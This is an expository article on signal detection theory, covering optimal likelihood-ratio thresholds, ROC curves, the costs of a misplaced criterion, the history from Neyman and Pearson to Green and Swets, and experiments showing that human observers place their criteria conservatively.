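When d′ is 0.5, the inspector should withdraw nearly everything, because only a very low score is reassuring enough to outweigh the prior and the costs. The hit rate in the table first falls and then rises as d′ increases. It is high at small d′ because the inspector withdraws nearly everything, and high again at large d′ because the scores separate the two states well.

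*Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of monkeys, uses the same formula to plot the best shift for each value of d′, and calls the result the "line of optimal response". A difference in bias is easy to misread without this line, because two observers with the same prior and costs should have different criteria if their d′ differs, and the one with the lower d′ should look more biased.

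### The slope of the ROC curve

Suppose the inspector lowers the criterion by a very small amount. The hit rate rises by the area of a thin strip under the danger curve, and the false-alarm rate rises by the area of a strip of the same width under the no-danger curve. The slope of the ROC curve at that point is the first increase divided by the second. The widths cancel, leaving the ratio of the two heights:

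slope at c = f(c | danger) / f(c | no danger) = Λ(c)

Ashby and Wenger use this result to prove that the ROC curve bends downward along its whole length if and only if the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the evidence. Such a curve is steep near the bottom left corner and shallow near the top right.

The expected loss has an equally simple form on the same graph, because it is linear in the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. Two points have the same expected loss if the extra hits at one exactly pay for its extra false alarms:

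(H₂ − H₁) / (F₂ − F₁) = P(no danger) × C_FA / (P(danger) × C_M) = β*

The points with a given expected loss lie on a straight line, and all such lines have slope β*. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, call them iso-performance lines and note that those further to the "northwest" have lower expected loss. In a data set, the numbers of dangerous and safe cases can replace the two priors, as they do in *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022).

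For the inspector, each line of equal expected loss rises by 0.49 percentage points in hit rate for every percentage point in false-alarm rate. The line through the bottom left corner, where he never acts, has an expected loss of 2.00. The line through the top right corner, where he always acts, meets the left edge of the graph at a hit rate of 51% and has an expected loss of 0.98. Higher lines have lower losses, so the best achievable line is the highest one that touches the ROC curve. With a d′ of 2, it touches the curve at 26% false alarms and 91.3% hits, and meets the left edge at a hit rate of 78.5%. The detector therefore gives him the same expected loss as one that catches 78.5% of the dangerous systems and never raises a false alarm.

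At the point of contact, the line and the curve have the same slope, so Λ equals β*. To the left of that point, the curve is steeper than the line, so lowering the criterion slightly gains more from hits than it loses from false alarms. To the right, the curve is shallower than the line, so lowering the criterion loses more than it gains.

The inspector can also use the lines to compare detectors. His earlier pass-fail test had an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. If its result came from a normally distributed score with a built-in cutoff, its d′ was about 2.5, so it discriminated better than the new detector. But its expected loss was higher, at 0.449 compared with 0.430 for the new detector, because its cutoff was too strict for his prior and costs. Moving that cutoff from 1.64 to 0.96 would have reduced the loss to 0.292.

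A test with only two results gives a single point between the two corners instead of a smooth curve. *The VOROS* (2024) covers such cases with the upper convex hull, the outline of a string stretched over the points from corner to corner. A point is optimal if a line of slope β* touches the hull there without crossing it. For the pass-fail test, the hull has two straight segments with slopes of 16 and 0.21, the likelihood ratios of a positive and a negative result. If β* lies between these slopes, the test's own point is the best one. If β* equals one of them, every point on that segment is equally good, because the two actions tie when Λ equals β*.

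### How much a misplaced criterion costs

The ROC curve is tangent to the best line, so a small move along the curve from the point where they touch stays very close to the line. The next table shows this for the inspector with a d′ of 2.

| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.36 (one standard deviation too low) | 99.1% | 63.9% | 0.645 |
| 0.64 (optimal) | 91.3% | 26.0% | 0.430 |
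| 0.82 (halfway to neutral) | 88.1% | 20.6% | 0.440 |
| 1.00 (neutral) | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0.473 |
| 1.64 (one standard deviation too high) | 63.9% | 5.0% | 0.771 |

An inspector who shifts the criterion half as far as he should loses an extra 0.010 per system, or about 2% of the optimal loss. One who doesn't shift it at all makes twice the error and loses roughly four times as much extra, 0.043 per system, or 10% of the optimal loss.

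The reason is that a score close to the optimal criterion makes the two actions almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one costs little. The cost of a wrong choice grows roughly in proportion to the distance from the criterion. Misplacing the criterion by a small amount δ therefore adds a thin triangle of loss, with an area of about

½ × d′ × P(no danger) × C_FA × f(c | no danger) × δ²

For the inspector this comes to 0.32 × δ².

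Von Winterfeldt and Edwards wrote in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (1973) that their fellow decision theorists had rediscovered such flat maxima "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times"; they published an article of the same title in 1982. They analysed experiments in which people earn money for correct answers, and argued that the payments give people little reason to find the best criterion. When both kinds of correct answer earned the same amount, a criterion one standard deviation from the optimum reduced expected earnings by about 10% or less.

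That percentage depends on where the payoff scale has its zero. Take a d′ of 2, equal priors and one cent for each correct answer. The best criterion earns 0.84 cents per trial and one that is a standard deviation off earns 0.74, a drop of 12%. But the error rate rises from 16% to 26%, an increase of nearly two-thirds. Adding a large enough fixed payment for taking part would make the percentage drop in earnings as small as one liked without changing the decision problem. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards suggest that it is better to compare the drop with what the observer gains by using the evidence. Tossing a coin earns 0.50 cents per trial, so the misplaced criterion loses 30% of that gain.

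By the same measure, the inspector's score is worth 0.55 per system, the difference between 0.98 and 0.43. A criterion halfway to neutral wastes 2% of that, a neutral one wastes 8%, and one that is a standard deviation too high wastes 62%. The loss curve is therefore flat near its minimum but soon steepens. It is also lopsided. For the inspector, being one standard deviation too strict is worse than being one too lenient, so if he is very unsure of the right criterion, he should lean towards withdrawing systems.

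The steepness of the curve also depends on how discriminable the evidence is. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards found the curve steepest at intermediate values of d′ and recommended a d′ between 2 and 3 to experimenters who want people to care about the criterion. If the distributions barely overlap, few readings fall between the right criterion and a wrong one. If they overlap almost completely, the two actions differ little in value over a wide range of readings.

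This holds for errors measured as distances along the scale. In practice, people often get β* itself wrong by misjudging the prior or the costs, and a weak detector is more vulnerable to that mistake. Staying at the neutral point means using a β* of 1 instead of 0.49, an error of a factor of two. This raises the expected loss from 0.430 to 0.473 when d′ is 2, from 0.798 to 0.919 when d′ is 1, and from 0.956 to 1.196 when d′ is 0.5. In the last case, the inspector would do better to ignore the score and withdraw everything.

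The importance of the extra loss also depends on the stakes. Multiplying every cost by a thousand multiplies the extra loss by a thousand but leaves the percentages unchanged. An error of 2% may not be worth an experimental subject's attention, but a hospital system that makes the same decision a million times a year has good reason to correct it.

### When the variances differ

So far we have assumed that the evidence is equally variable in dangerous and safe cases. We can check this by plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate). Landy shows that if both distributions are normal, the graph is a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation for safe cases divided by that for dangerous cases, so equal variances give a slope of 1.

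The baggage screeners worked under two instructions, which gives two points for each kind of weapon. The slope between the points is about 0.71 for familiar weapons and about 0.53 for unfamiliar ones. Taken at face value, these slopes mean that the evidence from dangerous bags was 1.4 to 1.9 times as variable as the evidence from harmless ones. The estimate is rough because it uses only two points averaged over 21 people, but the direction is plausible, since some weapons are obvious on an X-ray and others are nearly invisible. Memory experiments show the same pattern, but milder. *The Relationship Between Signal Detection Theory and Bayesian Decision Theory* (Hu, 2023) gives a typical ratio of 1.25 for telling studied words from new ones, and reports the explanation that people learn some words on the list better than others.

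If the danger distribution has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the *x*² terms no longer cancel:

ln Λ(*x*) = *x*²/2 − (*x* − *m*)²/(2*s*²) − ln *s*

When *s* is greater than 1, the danger distribution is wider and the likelihood ratio is a U-shaped function of the reading, so the optimal rule can be to act at both ends of the scale. Any β* above the lowest likelihood ratio is reached at two readings, which are that rule's boundaries. The usual d′ is also undefined, because the two distributions have no common standard deviation.

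Ashby and Wenger illustrate the problem with two danger distributions, one with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 2, the other with mean 1 and standard deviation 3. The table below applies the inspector's β* of 0.49 to both.

| Danger distribution | Optimal rule | Expected loss | Best rule with a single cutoff | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1.5, SD 2 | Act below −1.47 or above 0.47 | 0.851 | Act above 0.47 | 0.919 |
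| Mean 1, SD 3 | Act below −1.13 or above 0.88 | 0.803 | Always act | 0.980 |

In the second case, a single cutoff makes the detector useless to the inspector. Placing it at 0.88, where Λ equals β*, gives an expected loss of 1.154, which is worse than withdrawing every system. Solving Λ = β* gives the candidate boundaries, but acting whenever the score is above one of them isn't necessarily a good rule. Using both boundaries with the same scores reduces the expected loss from 0.980 to 0.803.

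In the second case, if an observer with a single cutoff lowers it below −0.5, his false-alarm rate exceeds his hit rate and his ROC curve dips below the diagonal. At a cutoff of −1.13, he acts on 87% of the safe systems and only 76% of the dangerous ones. The systems he leaves in service have very low scores, and most of them are dangerous if the two states are equally common. If he uses both boundaries instead, his curve stays above the diagonal and bends downward throughout.

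The second boundary often makes no practical difference. If the danger distribution has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.25, the ratio from the memory experiments, the inspector's boundaries are 0.57 and −7.7. Almost no system of either kind scores below −7.7, so a single cutoff at 0.57 is practically optimal.

The lower boundary also may not be real. Ashby and Wenger report that measured ROC curves are often lopsided, as unequal variances predict, but bend downward throughout, which a single cutoff on two normal distributions with unequal variances can't produce. Other pairs of distributions, including exponential ones, give lopsided curves while the likelihood ratio still rises steadily. Measured curves can't easily settle the matter. Hu explains that the predicted dip occurs only where both rates are close to 0% or 100%, and that it is so small there that sampling error can hide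 it. The lower boundary therefore depends on the shape of the distributions' far tails, where data are scarcest. Before withdrawing a system because its score is unusually low, the inspector should check whether systems known to be dangerous have produced such scores.

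## Where the rule came from and the other goals a threshold can serve

The inspector can calculate β* because he has a prior probability of danger and a loss for each error. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson assumed neither. They fixed the false-alarm rate and proved that the test with the highest hit rate compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold. Over the next three decades other researchers added losses to the problem, designed radio receivers around the solution and compared human observers with it. They pursued several goals, each of which leads to a likelihood-ratio test with its own threshold.

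### Neyman and Pearson's problem

According to Lehmann (1992), in *Introduction to Neyman and Pearson (1933)*, nineteenth-century statisticians tested hypotheses only sporadically and chose what to measure by intuition. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, wanted a general method for choosing. They began with a disagreement between two French mathematicians, Bertrand and Borel. Stars that appear close together in the sky may form a real group or may be close by chance, and the usual test calculated how improbable such closeness would be by chance. Bertrand thought no test of this kind could be reliable, but Borel thought one could be if the statistician measured a suitable feature.

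Neyman and Pearson agreed with Bertrand about any particular group of stars, because every exact arrangement is extremely improbable. But they thought tests could still serve as "rules to govern our behaviour" that keep the people who follow them from being wrong too often in the long run. Here, the hypothesis under test is "no danger" and rejecting it means acting, so their "errors of the first kind" are false alarms and their errors of the second kind are misses.

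Neyman and Pearson compared balancing the two errors to Laplace's problem of how many judges must vote against a prisoner to convict him. The answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, and on how much harm released criminals do. Neyman and Pearson left that judgment to the investigator and sought the set of observations that gives the most hits for any false-alarm rate the investigator will accept.

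Two tests with the same false-alarm rate can have noticeably different miss rates. In one of their examples, a statistician has five measurements from a normal distribution with a known mean and wants to detect a doubling of its standard deviation, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. She misses the change 42% of the time if she measures the spread around the known mean, and 49% of the time if she measures it around the average of her five measurements, as was probably common.

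### The lemma and its proof

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test that acts whenever Λ exceeds some positive number *k* has at least as high a hit rate as any other test with the same or a lower false-alarm rate. Neyman recalled much later that he and Pearson had needed about five years to formulate the problem properly, and had then solved it easily.

To prove it, let A be the set of observations on which the likelihood-ratio test acts, and let B be the set for a rival test whose false-alarm rate is no higher. The observations in both sets contribute equally to the two tests, so only the rest matter. Call them "A only" and "B only". Since B has no more false alarms in total, "B only" is no more probable than "A only" when danger is absent. Every observation in "A only" has a likelihood ratio above *k*, and every observation in "B only" has a ratio of *k* or less. Therefore

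P(A only | danger) ≥ *k* × P(A only | no danger) ≥ *k* × P(B only | no danger) ≥ P(B only | danger)

Adding back the shared observations shows that A's hit rate is at least as high as B's.

Responding "signal" to a possible observation raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and Λ is the ratio of the first increase to the second. When the false-alarm rate is capped, the observer gets the most hits by accepting the observations with the highest Λ first and working down until the cap is reached.

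With discrete evidence, there may be no cutoff that gives exactly the allowed false-alarm rate. The inspector's limit is 5%, but his false-alarm rate is 1.9% if he acts on four or more events and 8.0% if he acts on three or more. He can instead always act on four or more and toss a coin when he counts three, which brings his false-alarm rate to about 5% and raises his hit rate from 35% to about 47%. Randomising cannot lower the minimum expected loss, but it can raise the hit rate when the false-alarm rate is capped.

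### Wald's losses and the engineers' receivers

In a footnote to a second paper, *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori* (1933), Neyman and Pearson mentioned inspectors who test samples from mass production, where mistakes waste effort or cause financial loss. Abraham Wald made such losses part of the theory. In a 1939 paper, he treated testing and estimation as choices among possible decisions, with a numerical loss for each wrong choice. He judged a rule by its risk, meaning its expected loss in each possible state of the world, and proposed choosing the rule with the smallest maximum risk. His 1950 book, *Statistical Decision Functions*, developed this into a general theory that also covered when to stop collecting evidence.

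Engineers had a use for these ideas in radar, where an operator must decide whether a blip on a noisy screen is a plane or just noise (Acoustics Today, 2021). Two 1954 papers treated this kind of problem as statistical testing. In *Modern statistical approaches to reception in communication theory*, Van Meter and Middleton (1954) compared designing a receiver to designing a test, and judged receivers by risk in Wald's sense. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) imagined an observer who records a varying voltage for a fixed time and must say whether it contains a signal or only noise. They concluded that he should use a receiver that outputs the likelihood ratio, whichever of the existing definitions of "optimum" he prefers.

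For a signal of known shape in random noise, that receiver is quite simple. A chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) works out the case in which each reading contains independent, normally distributed noise with variance σ². The receiver multiplies each reading by the value the signal would have at that moment and adds up the products. For the fewest errors, it reports a signal when the sum exceeds

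σ² × ln(prior odds against a signal) + E/2

where E is the signal's energy, the sum of its squared values. To minimise expected loss instead, one replaces the prior odds with β*. To hold the false-alarm rate at a chosen level, one keeps the same sum and changes only the number on the other side of the comparison.

This also relates d′ to a physical quantity, the signal's energy E. The sum has a mean of zero without the signal and E with it, and its standard deviation is σ√E in both cases, so d′ is √E/σ. Quadrupling the energy therefore doubles d′. Dividing the cutoff by σ√E gives d′/2 + ln(β*)/d′, the formula for the optimal criterion on a normal evidence scale.

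### From receivers to human observers

Wesley Peterson and Theodore Birdsall worked in the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group. According to *Acoustics Today*, Wilson Tanner applied their mathematics to perception there. In *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, Tanner and Swets (1954) analysed how people detect a light against a uniformly lit background.

Psychologists had been measuring such abilities since Gustav Fechner's work of 1860, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science dates the theory's core ideas back more than a century. Fechner's successors knew that people sometimes report signals that aren't there, but they treated these false alarms mainly as a reason to correct the hit rate. Under the new theory, false alarms mattered as much as hits, because an experimenter needs both to separate an observer's sensitivity from his criterion.

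David Green, then a graduate student, and John Swets, a new assistant professor, joined this work at Michigan and extended it into a general theory of how people detect and discriminate stimuli, especially sounds. Their 1966 book, *Signal detection theory and psychophysics*, explains statistical decision theory and applies it to a wide range of experiments. It also covers Green's result that the area under an ROC curve equals the proportion of correct answers when an observer must say which of two intervals contained the signal. The book gave psychologists common methods and a way to compare people with an ideal observer.

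Green and Swets took the optimal threshold from statisticians and engineers. When their book appeared, the lemma was 33 years old and the likelihood-ratio receiver was 12. Later authors often credit them with the whole theory. *The role of the AC component in human perception of AC–DC hybrid electric fields* (2022), for example, says they "introduced" it. But in *Signal Detection by Human Observers*, Swets, Green and colleagues at MIT called the theory of signal detectability a derivation from the theory of statistical decision.

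### Five other goals

The lemma explains why Peterson and colleagues could recommend one receiver for so many purposes. Suppose an observer cares only about his hit rate and false-alarm rate, and never objects to more hits or fewer false alarms. For any false-alarm rate he chooses, a likelihood-ratio test can match it with at least as high a hit rate, breaking ties at random if the evidence is discrete. He therefore loses nothing by using such a test, and his goal affects only the cutoff.

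**Maximum likelihood** means choosing the state that makes the evidence more probable. The observer acts when Λ exceeds 1, ignoring the prior and the costs.

**Fewest errors** means minimising the probability of a mistake, P(danger) × (1 − H) + P(no danger) × F, where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. This is expected loss with equal error costs, so the cutoff is the prior odds against danger.

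**A fixed false-alarm rate** means maximising H while keeping F at or below a chosen level, such as 5%. The cutoff is the value of Λ that brings F to that level. If the evidence is normally distributed with equal variances, the criterion for 5% is 1.64 standard deviations above the no-danger mean, and the cutoff is the likelihood ratio at that point.

**Minimax loss** means making the larger of two risks as small as possible. MIT's *Deciding Between Two Simple Hypotheses* (2015) suggests choosing a cutoff this way. The risks are C_M × (1 − H) when danger is present and C_FA × F when it is absent. Raising the criterion increases the first and reduces the second, so with continuous evidence the larger risk is smallest at the value of Λ where the two are equal. With that cutoff, the observer has the same expected loss however common danger is.

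**Youden's index**, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, is H − F. This is the weighted difference in the proof that Tanner credits to Fox, with a weight of 1. Maximizing it therefore gives a cutoff of 1, the same as for maximum likelihood.

In the screening experiment, Youden's index for familiar weapons was 70 percentage points under the ordinary instruction (79 minus 9) and 65 under the stricter one (90 minus 25). By this standard the airport should keep the ordinary instruction, however harmful a missed weapon would be.

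Adding the same loss to both decisions about a dangerous system can change the minimax rule, but it doesn't change β*. The definition above counts only the extra loss from each error, but in the inspector's original table even a hit had a loss of 5, for repairs. If he includes that loss, his risk is at least 5 when the system is dangerous and at most 1 when it is safe. He can then minimize the larger risk only by withdrawing every system, whatever the test shows.

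### The assumptions behind each cutoff

The next table applies all these goals to the inspector's graded score, with a d′ of 2. As before, 2% of systems are dangerous and a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm.

| Goal | Cutoff on Λ | Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss | 0.49 | 0.64 | 91.3% | 26.0% | 0.430 |
| Maximum likelihood, or Youden's index | 1 | 1.00 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0.473 |
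| Minimax loss | 0.053 | −0.47 | 99.3% | 68.0% | 0.680 |
| False-alarm rate of 5% | 3.63 | 1.64 | 63.9% | 5.0% | 0.771 |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 14.2 | 2.33 | 37.2% | 1.0% | 1.27 |
| Fewest errors | 49 | 2.95 | 17.2% | 0.16% | 1.66 |

The inspector who aims for the fewest errors gets the worst result. He is wrong about only 1.8% of systems, compared with 26% for one who minimises expected loss, but his errors are mostly misses, and his total loss is nearly four times as large. His error rate is barely lower than the 2% he would get by never acting.

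Each cutoff would also minimise expected loss for some combination of prior and costs. Anyone who knows the cutoff and either the prior or the cost ratio can solve for the other.

| Goal | Implied C_M/C_FA if 2% of systems are dangerous | Implied prior if a miss costs 100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, or Youden's index | 49 | 0.99% |
| Minimax loss | about 920 | 15.8% |
| False-alarm rate of 5% | 13.5 | 0.27% |
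| False-alarm rate of 1% | 3.5 | 0.07% |
| Fewest errors | 1 | 0.02% |

Youden's index gives one percentage point of hits the same weight as one percentage point of false alarms. In a batch of 10,000 systems, 200 of them dangerous, one point of hits is two dangerous systems and one point of false alarms is 98 safe ones, so the index treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one system in a thousand were dangerous, the ratio would be 999. Despite its equal weights, the index therefore changes how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm whenever the proportion of dangerous systems changes, even if the consequences of a miss stay the same.

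The minimax inspector acts as if 15.8% of systems were dangerous, the prior that makes his problem hardest. If the true figure is 2%, his expected loss per system is 0.25 higher than it would be under the criterion meant for that prior. If half the systems are dangerous, his expected loss is still 0.68, while an inspector who kept the 2% criterion would lose about 4.5. Minimax protects against a badly wrong prior, but it is a poor choice for anyone with good data on how common the danger is. It still requires a cost ratio, so it doesn't help people who disagree about costs.

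### The case for a fixed false-alarm rate

A fixed false-alarm rate requires neither a prior nor a cost ratio. Setting a maximum for one kind of error is sometimes more natural than assigning costs to both (University of Wisconsin lecture notes, 2011). A committee might disagree about whether a miss is 20 or 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm, yet quickly agree that its inspectors may wrongly withdraw one safe system in 20. That limit also holds whatever the prior is. Neyman and Pearson's second paper of 1933 is largely about which useful conclusions hold whatever the prior probabilities are.

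The method can also work without knowledge of what dangerous cases look like. The inspector needs to know d′ to convert β* into a criterion on the evidence scale, and the optimal criterion ranges from −1.18 when d′ is 0.5 to 1.26 when it is 3. The criterion for a 5% false-alarm rate is 1.64 in both cases, because it depends only on the scores of safe systems. Neyman and Pearson proved that for normally distributed measurements with a known standard deviation, the same cutoff gives the best test against every alternative with a higher mean. They noted that in such cases, even knowing exactly how probable each alternative is would not improve the test. This is a considerable advantage because safe examples are usually plentiful and dangerous ones scarce, but it depends on danger always shifting the scores in the same direction.

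However, someone still has to choose 5% over 4% or 6%. Suppose a committee believes that 2% of systems are dangerous. In a batch of 10,000, going from 5% to 6% would produce 98 more false alarms and catch about 6.6 more dangerous systems, or one for every 15 false alarms. Going down to 4% would avoid 98 false alarms and miss about 8.1 more dangerous systems, or one for every 12. If the committee considers 5% better than either alternative, it is treating a miss as somewhere between 12 and 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Neyman and Pearson's proof already contains this trade-off, because they minimise the false-alarm rate minus a constant times the hit rate. The constant is how many points of false-alarm rate one point of hit rate is worth, and the chosen false-alarm rate determines it.

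Without an agreed prior, the 5% limit commits the committee only to a β* of 3.63. This makes agreement easier, because a member who thinks danger is rare and misses are terrible can support the same limit as one who thinks danger is fairly common and misses are less serious. But how heavily the limit weighs misses against false alarms also depends on the quality of the detector, which the committee probably didn't intend. At a 2% prior, a 5% false-alarm rate implies that a miss is 13.5 times as bad as a false alarm when d′ is 2, 32 times when it is 3 and about 200 times when it is 4. If engineers improve the detector and nobody revises the limit, it will catch more dangerous systems but still flag 5% of safe ones.

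The committee can keep the practical advantages of a fixed rate by calculating the implied cost ratio for a few plausible priors and checking whether its members accept the results. Sometimes the limit reflects a shortage of resources instead of a judgment about costs. Suppose the inspector considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm but has only enough repair crews to handle a 5% false-alarm rate. Hiring enough staff to raise the limit to 6% would prevent about 660 units of loss from misses and add 98 from false alarms, so the extra crews are worth up to about 560 units per batch to him.

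## Where human observers set the threshold

A screener or a radiologist usually has to set a threshold by feel. To find out how well people do this, psychologists tell them the prior probabilities and the payoffs, collect hundreds of their judgments and compare the criterion they used with the optimal one. Most people move the criterion away from the neutral point in the right direction, but not far enough. This is called conservative placement, though "conservative" here does not mean cautious. The inspector's β* is 0.49, so conservative placement would lead him to withdraw too few systems, whereas with a β* of 49 it would lead him to withdraw too many.

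### Measuring an observer's beta

Researchers infer a criterion from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. If the evidence is normally distributed with equal variances, the criterion's distance from the neutral point is

shift = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The likelihood ratio at the criterion is called the observed β, and it follows from

ln(observed β) = shift × d′

The airport screeners with a 70% hit rate and a 7% false-alarm rate had a d′ of 2.0 and a shift of 0.48, so their observed β was about 2.6. Half the bags in that experiment were dangerous, so a β of 2.6 would be optimal only if a false alarm were 2.6 times as bad as a miss. The screeners may have used a criterion in the laboratory that they had learned at airports, where weapons are rare.

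An observer is conservative if the observed β lies between 1 and β*, or equivalently if the shift is smaller than ln(β*)/d′. Green and Swets described this pattern in their 1966 book. In *Conservatism in a 2AFC Task*, Ackermann, Pomplun and Landy summarise the finding as an observed β closer to 1 than the ideal value when either the priors or the payoffs are unequal.

If the criterion varies randomly from trial to trial with a normal distribution, it affects the hit and false-alarm rates just as added noise in the evidence would, so measured d′ falls. The optimal criterion shift is larger when d′ is lower, so this variation doesn't justify the too-small shift that observers make.

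### Experiments with stated priors and payoffs

In most of these experiments, people choose between two alternatives such as left and right, rather than danger and safety. The mathematics is the same, and β* depends on the prior odds and the payoffs of one alternative against the other.

Ackermann, Pomplun and Landy showed six people two patches of visual noise for a fifth of a second and asked which one contained a faint striped pattern. In some sessions, the probability that the pattern was on the right varied from 41% to 64%. In others, the two sides were equally likely, but the reward for a correct answer varied from 40 to 250 on one side and stayed at 100 on the other, with a penalty of 100 for any error. The two sets of conditions had closely matched ideal thresholds, such as a β of 0.56 for a 64% chance of the right side and 0.57 for a reward of 250. The observers were conservative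 in both, but came closer to the optimum with unequal payoffs than with unequal priors.

That order is unusual. Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues (2020), in *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments*, list four studies in which payoffs produced the greater conservatism and only one exception. One of the four is a later experiment from the same laboratory, which Ackermann and Landy (2015) reported in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*.

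Locke and colleagues tested ten observers, three of whom were co-authors. The observers judged whether a striped patch tilted left or right, with the difficulty set so that each had a d′ of about 1. Before each session and after every 50 trials, they saw the probability of each tilt (25%, 50% or 75%) and the points for each correct answer (3 and 3, or 4 and 2). Errors earned no points. The experiment used seven combinations of priors and payoffs, with 600 scored trials for each.

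Eight of the ten observers were conservative for both priors and payoffs. Of these eight, five were significantly more conservative for payoffs than for priors and one was significantly more conservative for priors, but the average difference across the group was not significant. Another observer consistently moved the criterion in the wrong direction.

This experiment also tested whether the effects of priors and payoffs add, as the optimal rule requires. With a d′ of 1, the optimal shift is 1.10 for a 3-to-1 prior and 0.69 for a 2-to-1 reward ratio. In two of the seven conditions the less likely tilt earned more, so the optimal shift was the difference, 0.41. The observers' shifts in those conditions differed from the sum of their separate shifts for priors and payoffs (p = 0.039). This evidence against additivity is fairly weak, because the difference came mainly from four observers, the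 only ones best described by a model without additivity.

In a much larger experiment, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026, *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*) held β* at 3 for both kinds of information. They recruited 319 people online and asked them which of two squares, shown for 0.3 seconds, had more dots. One square had 100 dots and the other had 85. On some trials, a message stated that one side was three times as likely to be correct. On others, a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. The cue appeared either before or after the dots. The table gives median shifts, first for cues favouring the left and then for cues favouring the right.

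| Cue | Observed shift | Optimal shift | Observed as a share of optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, before the dots | 0.58, 0.55 | 0.76, 0.79 | 76%, 70% |
| Probability, after the dots | 0.75, 0.67 | 0.95, 0.91 | 79%, 74% |
| Reward, before the dots | 0.19, 0.23 | 0.69, 0.67 | 28%, 34% |
| Reward, after the dots | 0.30, 0.23 | 0.73, 0.74 | 41%, 31% |

Every shift fell significantly short of the optimum, and the shortfall was far greater for rewards. When the reward ratio was 3 to 1, the optimal β was 3, but participants behaved as if it were about 1.4.

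The result for probabilities depends on which prior is used. The experimenters told participants that the odds were 3 to 1 in favor of the cue, but made it correct on only 66% of trials, which is odds of about 1.9 to 1. Under the true odds, the optimal shifts fall to between 0.46 and 0.57, and the typical participant shifted too far in all four cases. Participants were unlikely to discover this because they received no feedback, and their criteria were the same in both halves of the experiment. They were conservative relative to the odds they had been told. The result for rewards doesn't have this problem because the points were real.

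### Priors learned from experience

Outside the laboratory, people have to estimate the prior from what they have seen. Norton, Acerbi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* by changing the prior without warning. Observers sorted tilted ellipses into two overlapping categories and learned after each trial which category had been correct. Every 80 to 120 trials, the probability of category A jumped to a new value between 20% and 80%.

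The observers did two versions of the task. In one, they saw an ellipse and named its category. In the other, they set the criterion directly by rotating a line before the ellipse appeared, and were correct if the ellipse fell on the appropriate side of the line. The second version let the experimenters see the criterion on every trial instead of inferring it from many responses.

No observer kept a fixed criterion. In the simplest model that fitted well, the observer keeps a running average of recent categories and mixes it with a permanent assumption that both categories are equally likely. In the naming task, the average had a weight of 58% and the assumption 42%. If the average correctly put category A at 80%, the mixture would give 67%, and the criterion would move only about half as far as it should. A more complicated model, in which the observer reasons correctly from wrong beliefs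 about how the prior changes, fitted about as well.

Each trial's influence on the running average also faded over roughly four to seven trials, while the prior stayed the same for about 100, so observers kept moving the criterion in response to chance runs. They were conservative on average but overreacted to the last few cases. For the same reason, a screener who has just found two knives in a row may be too suspicious for a few minutes, despite being too slow to adjust to a lasting change in how common knives are.

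### Five explanations for the shortfall

Researchers have proposed at least five causes of conservatism. The Zheng experiment is a useful test of them because β* is the same for its probability and reward cues. The next table gives the shifts that each explanation implies for a cue that favours the left and appears before the dots. Two explanations have an adjustable quantity that was fitted to the probability cue, so only their figures for rewards test them.

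| Explanation | Shift for probability cue | Shift for reward cue |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Optimal | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Observer overestimates d′ by 31% | 0.58 (matched) | 0.53 |
| Observer matches responses to the stated probability | 0.59 | 0 |
| Observer distorts probabilities and rewards | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Observer gives accuracy and gain equal weight | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Observer shifts in proportion to the slope of the payoff curve | 0.58 (matched) | 1.10 |

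**Misjudged distributions.** Kubovy suggested in 1977 that people overestimate how well they can discriminate. The optimal shift is ln(β*)/d′, so someone who believes d′ is larger than it is will shift too little. Zheng's participants also did the task without cues, reporting "high confidence" if they thought they had at least a 75% chance of being right. This requires the same strength of evidence as overruling a 3-to-1 cue, and the ideal shift was about 2. The median participant's shift was 0.73, where the chance of being right was only about 60%. People who overrate their evidence this much would be too ready to overrule a probability cue. Some participants may instead have ignored the percentages and used the high-confidence button for the clearer half of their answers.

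However, overestimation can't explain the results for rewards. Observers would have to overestimate by a factor of 1.3 when the cue was about probability and 3.6 when it was about reward, although the dots were the same. Locke and colleagues make a similar argument against overestimation as the sole cause of their own results.

Healy and Kubovy's 1981 explanation is probability matching, in which people try to give each answer about as often as it is correct. With a d′ of 1 and a 75% prior, the optimal observer shifts the threshold by 1.10 and chooses the likelier side on 89% of trials. Choosing it on only 75% requires a shift of 0.48. In the Zheng experiment, choosing the favoured side on 75% of trials would have required a shift of 0.59, almost exactly the observed median. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the optimal shift of 0.76 would have given a similar rate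 of 79%.

Matching also explains why people respond less to rewards, but it predicts too small a response. Rewards don't change how often each answer is correct, so a pure matcher would ignore them, whereas the participants reliably shifted towards the answer with the larger reward.

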